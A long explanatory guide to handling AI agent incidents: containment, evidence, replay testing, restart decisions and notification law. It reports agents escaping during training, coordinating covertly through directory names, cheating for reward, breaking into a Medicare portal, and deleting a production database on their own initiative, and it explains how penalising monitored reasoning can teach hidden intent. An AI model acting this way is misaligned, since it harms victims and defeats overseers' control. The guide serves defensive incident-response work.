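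**Cutting the network** may not stop work the agent has started elsewhere. In July, OpenAI's agents used a customer's application on Modal as a base, and a program left there could have kept running after OpenAI disconnected its own machines.

**Pausing all similar agents** makes sense when a fault in the model or its training may affect every copy. About 700 agents were taking part in July, so stopping one would have achieved little. OpenAI can pause its training runs without cutting off customers, but a pause would be much harder for a company whose agents answer customers all day. IT-Administrator's *KI gegen KI* reports that OpenAI paused its training runs in September after a small escape, its second such pause in three months. The Key Practices mainly address training and evaluation, so a wide stop may not always be the right default for deployers.

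When a company buys software with AI built in, either the vendor or the customer's chief information officer might claim the authority to shut it down, according to IT Brew. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, but it wouldn't settle who may stop a single customer's agent.

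Check Point considers a complete stop a last resort for an agent that is merely overzealous, but calls for an immediate, automatic stop if an attacker has hijacked the agent. Responders often can't tell the two cases apart in the first hour, so pausing the session is usually a reasonable compromise. A pause is easy to reverse if the agent turns out to have been doing its job.

### The cost of an hour

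Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the four and a half days of the July attack. The average rate was:

17,600 actions ÷ 108 hours ≈ 163 actions an hour

This is the combined rate for hundreds of agents. At that rate, the agents would have taken about 163 more actions if responders had taken an hour to decide to stop them. An automatic stop that worked within a minute would have allowed about three.

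The pace varied widely around this average. On the busiest day the agents took 7,677 actions, or about 320 an hour. Google's investigators recorded a much faster burst in another attack, when an agent made 27 requests in 23 seconds to find out what a stolen cloud account was allowed to do. At that rate, an agent that took one minute to stop would make about 70 requests in that time. These figures come from @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*, a Japanese report on the attack tool ARTEX.

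Counting actions is a poor way to measure harm, because most of those in July failed and a single successful one can be disastrous. The time an attacker needs to reach something valuable is more useful to a defender:

- **Stolen passwords:** attackers use them an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, according to research by the security company Elastic that MeriTalk cites.
- **Deep access to a company's systems:** in one campaign using ARTEX, this usually took about four hours from the first compromised account, and 15 minutes in the fastest case, @IT reports from Google's findings.
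- **Privileged access:** the FBI found that the fastest ARTEX intrusions got there in under three hours from first choosing a target. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) stresses that this is not an average.
- **A first victim:** an attacker exploiting a newly announced flaw in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, broke into a real organisation less than four hours after starting to build the attack. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* takes this from an investigation by the security company GreyNoise.

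These times aren't directly comparable because they start and end at different points. Elastic's figure also describes attackers in general, not only those using agents. But Google's figures suggest that a team that needs an hour could often still prevent deep access if it noticed the first compromised account, though not in the fastest cases. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping its agents five and a half hours after the alert, which would have been too late even in a typical case.

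### CISA's alert and the authority to act

On 30 November 2026, CISA published an alert about attackers who use agentic offensive frameworks, including ARTEX. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that the agency has observed and responded to numerous incidents in the United States. The victims were federal civilian agencies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and critical infrastructure operators. MeriTalk points out that CISA gave no number and did not name the federal agencies.

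CISA found that the frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more varied routes, but do not change attackers' methods or the flaws they exploit. Much of the advice is therefore familiar, such as patching promptly, dividing networks and giving each account as few permissions as possible. To detect these attacks, CISA recommends looking for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.

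For containment, organisations should identify who owns each system and designate "authorized users" to carry out actions that the organisation has approved and tested beforehand. Testing shows what else an action will break. CISA also wants organisations to rehearse playbooks for four kinds of attack:

- exploitation of a system that faces the public
- compromise of an account or other identity
- abuse of the permissions that let programs call one another
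- exposure of passwords and other secrets

CISA's alert doesn't address whether software may take these actions without a person. The Cloud Security Alliance goes further in a draft briefing that draws on a meeting of more than 800 security chiefs, some from organisations that had already been attacked. The Alliance lists approval chains that still need a human signature among the hardest gaps to close, and wants business leaders to choose which decisions they can delegate to agents, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*. Most organisations could start with ordinary software that pauses one session when an alert meets fixed conditions.

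### A rule for automatic stops

A simple comparison can help decide which stops to automate. Stop without waiting for a person when:

chance the alert is true × harm per hour × hours until a person decides > cost of a false stop

Suppose that when the invoice agent goes wrong, it loses the company €10,000 an hour in unrecoverable payments. At night, the on-call engineer needs two hours to wake up, log in and reach a decision. Pausing the agent by mistake costs €200 in staff time. These figures are invented. The chances that an alert is real come from the monitoring example in the previous section, where about 0.9% of alerts were real with one monitor and about 15% with a second check.

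| Situation | Chance alert is true | Hours until decision | Expected harm | Cost of false stop | Stop automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, one monitor | 0.9% | 2 | €180 | €200 | No |
| Night, second check | 15% | 2 | €3,000 | €200 | Yes |
| Weekday, clerk answers in three minutes | 15% | 0.05 | €75 | €200 | No |
| Night, shut down the whole payment system | 15% | 2 | €3,000 | €20,000 | No |

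The same alert justifies an automatic pause at night but not during the day, when a clerk can look at it almost immediately. Even at night, it justifies pausing the agent but not shutting down the payment system. An operator can therefore automate narrow stops that cause little disruption, even when its alerts are fairly unreliable, and leave more disruptive stops to a named person.

The rule favors waiting slightly too much because it counts the full cost of a false stop, which the company incurs only if the alert is false. A more exact rule would multiply that cost by the probability that the alert is false. The correction is small here because most alerts are false.

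More seriously, the rule assumes harm accumulates steadily, but an intruder who collects credentials can do more damage in the second hour than in the first. RAND warns that containment may not work at all if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Operators should therefore apply the rule to the harm they expect by the end of the delay rather than the harm visible when the alert arrives.

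An operator may also wait too long to stop an agent because it counts only its own losses and leaves out harm to other people. When OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, they avoided losing a test run, while much of the later damage fell on Hugging Face.

False stops can do more harm as they accumulate. Check Point warns that if security tools interrupt work too readily, users will look for ways to avoid them. An attacker who knows what triggers a stop could also trigger one deliberately to shut down the company's agents.

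In a hospital, stopping an agent and leaving it running may both endanger lives. Suppose an agent schedules medicine deliveries to wards. If it goes wrong, a patient may get the wrong drug, but if software shuts it down by mistake, another patient may miss a dose. Nobody has reliable enough figures to compare those risks during an alert. The hospital needs a way to stop the agent without interrupting care, such as freezing the last schedule a pharmacist approved and having nurses confirm each delivery. Clinicians should design and test that fallback before the agent goes into use.

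The rule also fails when the harm is over before anyone can act.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held the live data those companies relied on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

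PocketOS's AI agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when its credentials didn't match. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It found a key in an unrelated file. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, PocketOS had created that key to manage web domains and didn't know it could also be used to delete data.

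The deletion took nine seconds. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the latest backups were deleted too because they were in the same volume. PocketOS's most recent usable backup was three months old, so its customers could no longer see bookings made since then (Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*). Crane says the company had given the agent explicit safety rules.

None of the six measures would have helped after those nine seconds. A stop that took a minute would have come 51 seconds too late, and pausing every agent in the company wouldn't have restored any bookings. Blocking the deletion beforehand would have prevented the loss, as would limiting the key to managing domains.

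Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. By 27 April it had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's ability to recover the data saved PocketOS, but the rental companies still had to manage for days without their recent records.

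Railway also now delays deletions by software for 48 hours, as it already did for deletions through its website, so a customer can undo them. Software deletions had previously been immediate, which made the nine seconds decisive. With the delay, people have time to respond and don't have to act quickly. Operators could delay payments, outgoing emails and changes to permissions in the same way.

Other companies may not get their data back. In another case, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

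### Faster response or less exposure

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, doubts that better detection can close the gap between attackers and defenders. Roth says in Help Net Security that an alert may arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. Roth proposes "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what attackers can reach to only the functions people need. Companies would have to justify every open port, plugin, long-lived credential and connection to a supplier, and would withdraw some services altogether.

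Part of the argument is that agents make attacking skill less scarce. Skilled attackers used to be rare, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left most organisations to simple automated scans. Agents can examine even an obscure company's old web addresses and forgotten programs in detail, so being small or unusual no longer gives much protection.

Others put more weight on speed. John Harmon of Elastic told MeriTalk that defenders can't answer machine-speed intrusions with only human-speed processes. He wants AI to help sort alerts and respond while people oversee the critical decisions. Chester Wisniewski of Sophos told TechTarget that attacks by agents are noisy as well as fast, so defenders who notice one should act immediately. Both men work for companies that sell detection and response tools.

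Roth wants to reduce the harm per hour, and Harmon wants to reduce the number of hours it continues. Either approach helps against an attack that lasts all night, but only Roth's helps against a nine-second deletion, so it is the better place to start for actions a company can't undo.

It also has limits. Hugging Face's core service is accepting files from strangers, and the agents got in through the software that processes those files, according to SC Media's *Why human-speed defense has failed*. The company could restrict what that software could reach, but it couldn't withdraw the service without giving up its business. SC Media suggests starting from the most harmful action, such as a payment or a theft of credentials, and working backwards through each barrier that should prevent it. At PocketOS, that exercise would have led from the database to a key with far too much access.

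The PaperCut attacks give some evidence that inner barriers matter. GreyNoise identified 395 affected organisations, but the attacker gained administrator control of the whole network at only 12 of them. Strong defences may not explain all of that difference, since the attacker may not have tried equally hard everywhere. Still, defenders often have something left to protect after a break-in, and a fast response is useful only when they do.

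Automatic responses can fail too. Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks* cites a Cloud Security Alliance warning that when agents attack several sites within moments of each other, the load can slow or disable logging and automated response tools. Fastly sells protection against such floods, but any operator can test its own automatic stop by generating thousands of harmless alerts and timing how long the stop takes to work.

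## Investigating the incident and deciding when to restart

Repairs can destroy the evidence of why an agent went wrong. Rebuilding a server wipes the files the agent left there, and an updated model may never repeat the behaviour. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that responders record every containment step and make forensic copies before they contain an incident. Copying first would be wrong for an agent that is moving money, because copying can take hours. Pausing the agent and revoking its keys destroy little evidence, so responders can do both immediately and then make the copies before anyone deletes or rebuilds anything.

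### What to preserve

In Key Practice 5, NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to keep enough evidence to reconstruct what the agent did, according to National Law Review. The table lists some other items a deployer would need.

| Evidence | What it can show | How investigators lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory, with timestamps | The order in which the agent read, reasoned and acted | The harness keeps only a summary |
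| Tool calls, with inputs and results | What the agent requested and what it got back | The log records "payment completed" and nothing else |
| Rejected actions | How long the agent had been trying, and which controls held | The system logs only successes |
| Prompts and the agent's stored notes | Whether anybody instructed the action | Someone edits the prompt while fixing the problem |
| Model version and settings (for developers, also weights and checkpoints) | Whether an update changed the behaviour | The provider retires the version |
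| Environment image, a full copy of the agent's machine | Files, scripts and accounts the agent left behind | Staff rebuild the machine |
| Network logs | Connections missing from the trajectory, such as those a script made later | Routine deletion |
| Web pages and documents the agent read | Text that misled the agent or gave it orders | The owner or an attacker changes the page |

The harness should save the text of each web page exactly as the agent received it, because an investigator may not be able to recover that text from the address alone. An attacker can plant an instruction on a page and remove it after the agent reads it. An investigator who visits the page a week later would find nothing suspicious and might record a hijacking as a control incident. A website can also show different pages to different visitors.

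Many companies would not have most of this evidence. Fortuna (2026), in *When the AI lies to its own logs*, warns that companies often log only status events, so an investigator can see that an agent finished a task but not why it chose one course over another. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that investigations of agents fail without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. That presumably means everything needed to rerun the agent under the same conditions. The model may still produce different output when rerun, so the Coalition for Secure AI wants operators to keep its raw output from the time of the incident.

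Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the records. The SANS Institute asks whether a company could prove this or could only say that it found no evidence of tampering. A company can prove it by, for example, computing a hash of each record as the harness writes it and storing the hashes on a separate system. If someone later changes a record, its hash will no longer match the stored one. Hashing can't detect a record that was false from the start, which can happen when an agent writes its own log.

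### Testing the agent's own account

The written confession that headlines attributed to the agent after the PocketOS deletion is weak evidence of why it acted. When asked why it did something, a model writes a new, plausible explanation based on the conversation so far. The reasoning it wrote before acting is more useful, but it may also be incomplete or biased.

An investigator should treat both as claims and compare them with records the agent couldn't edit. Suppose the invoice agent writes that it paid €4,000 because "the clerk approved this order". The harness log would show whether the agent received a message from the clerk, and the mail server would show whether the clerk sent one. If neither has such a message, the explanation is false, but the investigator still doesn't know why the agent paid.

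AI models that help with the investigation may accept the agent's account too easily. METR had this problem when it analyzed the July trajectories using models similar to those under investigation. The rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the analysis, which METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Similarly, a model's own reasoning persuaded a monitor at Anthropic, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

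The Key Practices therefore call for people to verify the key facts and for models from outside the original model's family to cross-check them. A model from the same family may have the same blind spots. Another developer's model is less likely to, but a persuasive argument can still mislead it. Investigators could have one model read only the agent's actions and their results while another also reads the agent's reasoning, and then look closely wherever the two models disagree.

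People can't read thousands of trajectories, but they can check the original logs for the few facts the conclusions depend on, such as the first wrong step and the instructions in force at the time. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may target the analysis tools. Planted text that hijacked one agent could also hijack the model reading its transcript, so that model should be isolated from live systems. Investigators also need to check beforehand that the model will accept attack code, since commercial models refused attack code from Hugging Face in July.

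### Finding a cause when behaviour varies

Because agents behave differently between runs, a single replay is weak evidence. In the British tests of July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If an incident recurred at that rate, one replay would look normal 92% of the time, and an investigator would need about 36 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour again.

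Investigators can rarely work out the true rate of a behaviour from old logs. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. BTW Media explains that dividing the two numbers does not give a reliable rate, because the runs differed in model, task, configuration and opportunity, and four of the six reached the same organisation. Eurasia Review gives a similar warning about the British figures, which come from tests with some safeguards switched off. Investigators have to repeat the same situation many times to measure a rate.

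Investigators can restore the agent to the moment before its first wrong step, with copies of everything it had read and fake versions of the services it used. They run it repeatedly without changes to get a baseline, then change one condition at a time.

In this invented example, the agent received a €4,000 invoice with no purchase order and paid it under another supplier's order. The payment software allowed the payment because it compared only the amounts. Investigators replay the decision 50 times under each condition, using a fake bank.

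| Condition | Wrong payments in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Everything as it was on the day | 20 (40%) |
| Previous version of the model | 18 (36%) |
| Invoice without the words "overdue, pay today" | 12 (24%) |
| Order search limited to the supplier's own orders | 6 (12%) |
| Instructions to send invoices without an order to the clerk | 4 (8%) |
| Both the limited search and the instructions | 0 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. A rough test is to divide the difference between two rates by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if investigators repeated the experiment. For the word "overdue", the standard error is:

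√(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 50 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.092, or 9.2 percentage points

The difference of 16 points is 1.7 times the standard error, and investigators usually want at least 2 times. With 200 runs of each condition and the same percentages, the standard error would halve and the effect would be clear. The effects of the limited search and the new instructions are already clear, at 3.4 and 4.0 times the standard error. The model version makes no detectable difference.

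This incident had several causes. The agent had no instruction for handling an invoice without an order, its search returned other suppliers' orders, and the payment software did not compare suppliers. The wording on the invoice may also have contributed. If the company had added only the missing instruction, the agent would still have made the wrong payment in 8% of runs.

Zero wrong payments in 50 runs doesn't prove the problem is gone. If the true rate were 6%, a clean set of 50 would still occur about one time in 20. At that rate, a company that receives ten such invoices a week could expect two or three wrong payments a month. So it should also make the payment software compare suppliers, because that check works however the agent behaves.

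A model may behave differently in a replay if it notices that the bank is fake. Anthropic's models were more willing to attack when they believed they were in a simulation. Investigators should make the copies realistic and search the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test.

### Causes outside the agent

Under the Key Practices, operators should find the root cause as well as fix the flaw the agent exploited, according to a Russian news report, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI attributed the July incident to cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals. Patching the package server would not have removed any of these causes.

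Investigators can use replays to identify a missing instruction, but to learn why it was missing and why nobody noticed, they have to interview people and look at how the organisation works. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied three established safety-engineering methods to a hypothetical coding agent inside an AI company. It found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise sound control useless, and that published safety frameworks can leave outsiders unable to verify who is responsible for what. The invoice company might discover that a colleague deleted the instruction while shortening the prompt, and that no one was required to test the new version before it went live.

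Developers have more to examine. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether training caused the behaviour. Outside experts would need to run the models and analyse training data to answer these questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI gave METR far less access than that. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader because it includes transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

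A deployer that rents its model can't trace a fault back to training, but it can give the provider its replay results and ask whether other customers have reported the same behaviour. It should also examine any similar agents it runs, as the Key Practices advise. Either of the invoice company's two other agents may have made smaller payments that nobody noticed.

### Conditions for restarting

Under Key Practice 7, operators verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume work. This matters because OpenAI resumed testing in July 2026 after rebuilding a server, even though the agents' behaviour had not changed.

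Operators should rebuild the agent from verified copies of the model, harness, machine images and tool settings. A recent backup may not be clean. For example, if an agent made its first wrong payment on Friday but the logs show it editing its own notes on Tuesday, the copies must date from before Tuesday. Operators should then replace every credential the agent accessed, or every credential it could read if the logs are incomplete.

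They also look for anything the agent left outside the rebuilt machine, such as new accounts, scheduled jobs, mailbox forwarding rules and messages to other agents. This search is hard because agents can use ordinary features in unexpected ways. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes how the agents put their messages in directory names after OpenAI rebuilt its package server.

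Staff then test the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and stop mechanisms. They can send a test alert and repeat the stand-down drill on the rebuilt system.

The agencies also suggest replaying the incident to check that the stronger controls would have caught it. Staff feed the recorded actions into the rebuilt system, whether or not the agent would choose them again. The payment software should refuse the old €4,000 payment and raise an alert. Staff should then try variations, such as two payments of €2,000, because a control that blocks only the original actions won't stop an agent that gets the same result another way.

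The last condition is a written decision. Lambros argues that recovery has to produce both repaired software and evidence for the people who govern the system. The invoice company's record might look like this.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What caused it? | Missing instruction, search too broad, suppliers not compared |
| What is still uncertain? | The effect of urgent wording on invoices |
| What did staff test? | Alert, pause, key revocation, the original payment and ten variations |
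| What risk remains? | The agent may still attempt a wrong payment, and the software should refuse it |
| What limits apply at first? | €500 per payment for four weeks, with a clerk reviewing each one |
| When must the agent stop again? | After one wrong payment or three refused attempts in a day |
| Who accepts the risk? | The finance director, who reviews the decision in four weeks |

The person who signs off on the restart should have the authority to keep the agent off, and preferably shouldn't be the manager whose team is doing the agent's work by hand. If investigators never find the cause, the company can still restart the agent with permissions that make the same action impossible. It should record the cause as unknown, because a guess could mislead whoever investigates the next incident.

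### Repairing a model that is still in training

An incident during training poses an extra problem because the repair can change what the model learns. The agencies' answer is "training-safe recovery", which National Law Review describes as recovery that doesn't reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make future bad behaviour harder to detect.

During training, a developer rewards successful attempts, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in them. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds one time in 20, while an attempt that uses an accidental internet connection always succeeds. If training continues, or if the developer restarts it with those attempts still in the data, the model learns to look for a way to get online.

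Punishing the behaviour can backfire as well. If a monitor catches 80% of these workarounds and the developer penalises them, the other 20% still earn the full reward, so training favours the kinds the monitor misses. Penalising suspicious written reasoning may also teach the model to leave its intentions out of that reasoning.

A safer procedure is to pause training, close the route so the workaround fails, and discard the affected attempts. The developer then returns to a checkpoint from before the model first earned rewards this way, which may be well before anyone noticed an incident. OpenAI's agents were using the package server to get online by 26 May, so a checkpoint from late June might already have contained the problem. Going back that far wastes weeks of expensive computing, which gives developers a reason to try a quicker fix.

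Before restarting the model, the developer should test it on versions of the incident that weren't used in the repair and check what share of misbehavior the monitor catches. If the model misbehaves less often but the monitor misses a larger share of the remaining cases, the repair may have hidden part of the problem.

Deployers seldom train models, but their records may end up in training data. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tracking whether user inputs are used for training. A company that shares an incident transcript with its provider should ask the provider not to use it in ordinary training.

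### Privacy and deletion

According to MeriTalk, participants at NIST's workshop pointed out that the records that investigators need also contain sensitive information. Theft of the invoice agent's archived trajectories, which include suppliers' names and bank details, could do more harm than the original incident.

One compromise is to keep some records longer than others. SC Media recommends that each evaluation run have a dated record of the harness version, network policy, permitted targets, and model and safeguard settings. Such a record needs little or no personal data, so a company could keep it for years and delete the full trajectory after a few months. If the company later discovered a faulty configuration, it could still identify the affected runs, but it might not be able to find out what the agent did in them.

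Once an incident is known, the company should suspend routine deletion of the relevant records and move them to a separate encrypted store. Only a few people should have access, and the store should log every access. Investigators can often work with masked names and account numbers, with the originals secured in case a court or a victim needs them. The company should also set an end date for the suspension, or it will gradually build up a permanent archive of private data.

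A deletion request from a supplier's employee doesn't always override such a hold. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, lets an organisation keep personal data it needs for a legal claim. The exception wouldn't justify keeping every customer's data in case a claim arises.

### Candour and legal privilege

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident, focused on faults in the system instead of blame. If an engineer admits to having dismissed an alert, colleagues can fix the alert, but the admission could also help someone who sues the company.

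Legal privilege protects some confidential communications between a client and its lawyers from disclosure in court. National Law Review notes that the Key Practices don't mention privilege and advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. This advice comes from lawyers, and following it can make the findings harder to share. If only a small group may read them, the engineers who run similar agents may not learn from them. Sharing a privileged report with outsiders may also end the protection.

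Legal privilege generally doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a company gains little by passing its logs through a lawyer. It could write a factual report with the timeline, test results and repairs, which engineers can use and victims may receive, and keep legal advice about liability in a separate document. The reasons for people's decisions are the hardest material to place in one document or the other, and OpenAI left them out of its public report on the July incident.

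## Telling affected parties, governments and the public

An investigation can take weeks, but an outsider whose password an agent has stolen needs to change it immediately, so the first notices have to go out while many facts are still missing. Key Practices 8 to 10 cover notices to affected parties, the government and the public. They come last in the document, but National Law Review describes them as work that continues throughout an incident.

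### Who hears first

A sensible order for notifications starts with the people who can still prevent harm. The timings below are suggestions, and any legal or contractual deadline overrides them.

| Recipient | First notice | What they need at once | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders whose systems the agent entered or used | Within hours | Times, network addresses, accounts, keys to revoke, a contact who answers | The cause, the full trajectory |
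| Model or cloud provider | Within hours | Account and session details, a request to stop related activity and keep the logs | Estimates of the damage |
| Authorities | By the legal deadline, or immediately if lives or essential services are at risk | What happened, who is affected, whether it is continuing | Root cause, final figures |
| Customers | When they need to act, or when a contract requires it | Whether the incident affects their data or service, and what to do | Technical details |
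| The public | After the victims know, unless people need to protect themselves sooner | A short factual account and a date for the next one | Attack details that others could reuse |

If only the model provider can stop the agent, the operator should call the provider first. Otherwise, different people can send these notices at the same time.

Practice 8 covers third parties that were not the agent's final target, such as the owners of the four outside accounts that OpenAI's agents used in July. If agents used an account as a relay, its password has been exposed, and investigators tracing the attack may mistake its owner for the attacker. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI was notifying the service owners directly. The agents also used public websites for pasting text, capturing web requests and dropping off files. They did not break into these sites, so there was no damage to repair,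 but the sites may have held copies of the agents' messages. An operator should ask such sites to preserve the messages before they are routinely deleted.

The maker of any software the agent exploited also needs early notice, with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The public should get that detail later, because other attackers could use it before a fix is available.

The first notice to a victim can be short. Suppose the invoice company discovers that its agent has changed records in a supplier's system. It could write:

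> Between 22:10 on Friday and 03:05 on Saturday (UTC), an AI agent that we operate changed bank details in your supplier portal without permission. We know of two altered records. The agent used account AP-07 from the network address below. We have stopped the agent and disabled our copy of the key. We don't yet know whether it read anything else. Please block the account, check its recent changes and keep your logs. Our security lead is available on the number below all weekend and will write again by 18:00 today.

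Practice 8 recommends that the company follow up by sharing timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. Under Practice 9, operators file the reports the law requires and then voluntarily send information about control incidents and near-misses to the NIST and NSA centres that work on AI. Those voluntary reports should explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised. Practice 10 calls for public disclosure, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA.

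### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given the agent a research question about medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. When the website blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to run its own instructions on the server.

In November, the Australian parliament received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructed the timeline from these messages. The table draws on that article and on *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, also from Information Age.

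| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | 83 |
| Agency staff find the email | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 84 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and informs the national cyber security centre | 15 September | 88 |
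| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
| The government announces it | 24 September | 97 |

Ariel Parnes, writing in TechRadar, puts the notification delay at 84 days. Parnes probably counted from the breach on 18 June, US time, to the email on 10 September, Australian time. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days.

OpenAI was unaware of the breach for at most 54 of those days and knew about it for at least 29. It attributed the second period to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The flaw was still there in September, when Services Australia checked, so anyone else who found it could have used it until then.

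The email was reasonably informative. OpenAI explained how the model got in, listed what it had read, disclosed that it had created a small test file on the server, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI described the incident as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox where the public reports possible flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and a weekend added to the delay. A phone call to the national cyber security centre would probably have saved several days, as would an alert on any message in the inbox that describes an actual intrusion.

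Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable. He raised the matter with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set up a task force to consider possible offences, a police referral and new legislation. The Australian Signals Directorate joined a forensic investigation, and the minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. The government also signalled national AI standards that may require companies to report accidental hacks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

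The direct damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the portal held only aggregate data. Marles also described the agent's contact with three other Australian sites as normal. But documents tabled later show that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Operators should report failed attempts too, since the target may want to check whether they really failed.

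By Parnes's count, Google took longer than OpenAI, roughly four months, to confirm an intrusion by its Gemini model. The two delays aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's ended with a private email to the victim, and a company may tell a victim privately long before it confirms anything in public. To judge Google fairly, we would need to know when it discovered the intrusion and when it first contacted the victim.

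### Early notice or accurate notice

OpenAI's reason for waiting has some merit. A company that reviews billions of old runs, as OpenAI did, will find many suspicious ones that turn out to be harmless. If it reported each of them immediately, recipients might stop reading the notices. National Law Review's *Cyber Incident Response*, written by lawyers who advise on data breaches, warns that a notice with few facts and no timeline can be counterproductive. But it also notes that many business contracts require notice within 24 to 72 hours.

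Early accounts are often incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to add to their July statements later, which was embarrassing, but the early notices still let the known victims start their own checks.

American health regulators have rejected the argument for waiting until an investigation is finished. OSF Healthcare, a hospital group, discovered a ransomware attack on 23 April 2021 and notified patients and the government on 1 October, after its investigators had finished. It paid $552,250 to settle the case. According to Mondaq's *Delayed Notification Of Cyberattacks May Trigger HIPAA Breach Notification Rule*, the regulator counts the 60-day limit for notification from discovery, and expects an organisation that doesn't yet know the full scope to report what it has and add to it later.

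The principle applies to agents better than the number does. OpenAI took 29 days to notify Australia, which would have met a 60-day limit but left a government server open to attack. If a 72-hour limit had run from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. Faster notification would have removed less than a third of the delay. The rest came from slow detection, which a notification deadline cannot fix.

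It is better for an operator to give early notice to anyone who can act on it. The operator should contact a victim once it has good evidence that its agent entered the victim's system, even if it can't explain why. It can wait a few days before writing to customers who don't need to do anything. Each notice should separate what the operator has confirmed from what it suspects, and give a time for the next update. "We found no evidence that the agent read patient records" is useful only if the recipient also knows which records the operator checked.

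### Reporting duties in December 2026

A few laws require AI companies to report incidents, but most apply only when the harm is severe. The entries for California, New York and the EU describe those laws as they stood in the first half of 2026. Legislators may have changed them since, so a response plan should record when a lawyer last checked each reporting requirement.

| Law | Status | Trigger | Deadline and recipient |
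|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, one of the most computationally expensive models | 15 days from discovery, to the state Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A similar definition, after amendments | 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
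| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to property | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with those rules | Applies to companies that signed it | The same, with separate deadlines by type of harm | First report in 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm |
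| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone most of these duties to December 2027 | A serious incident involving a system in a listed field, such as hiring | Generally 15 days, to the national regulator |
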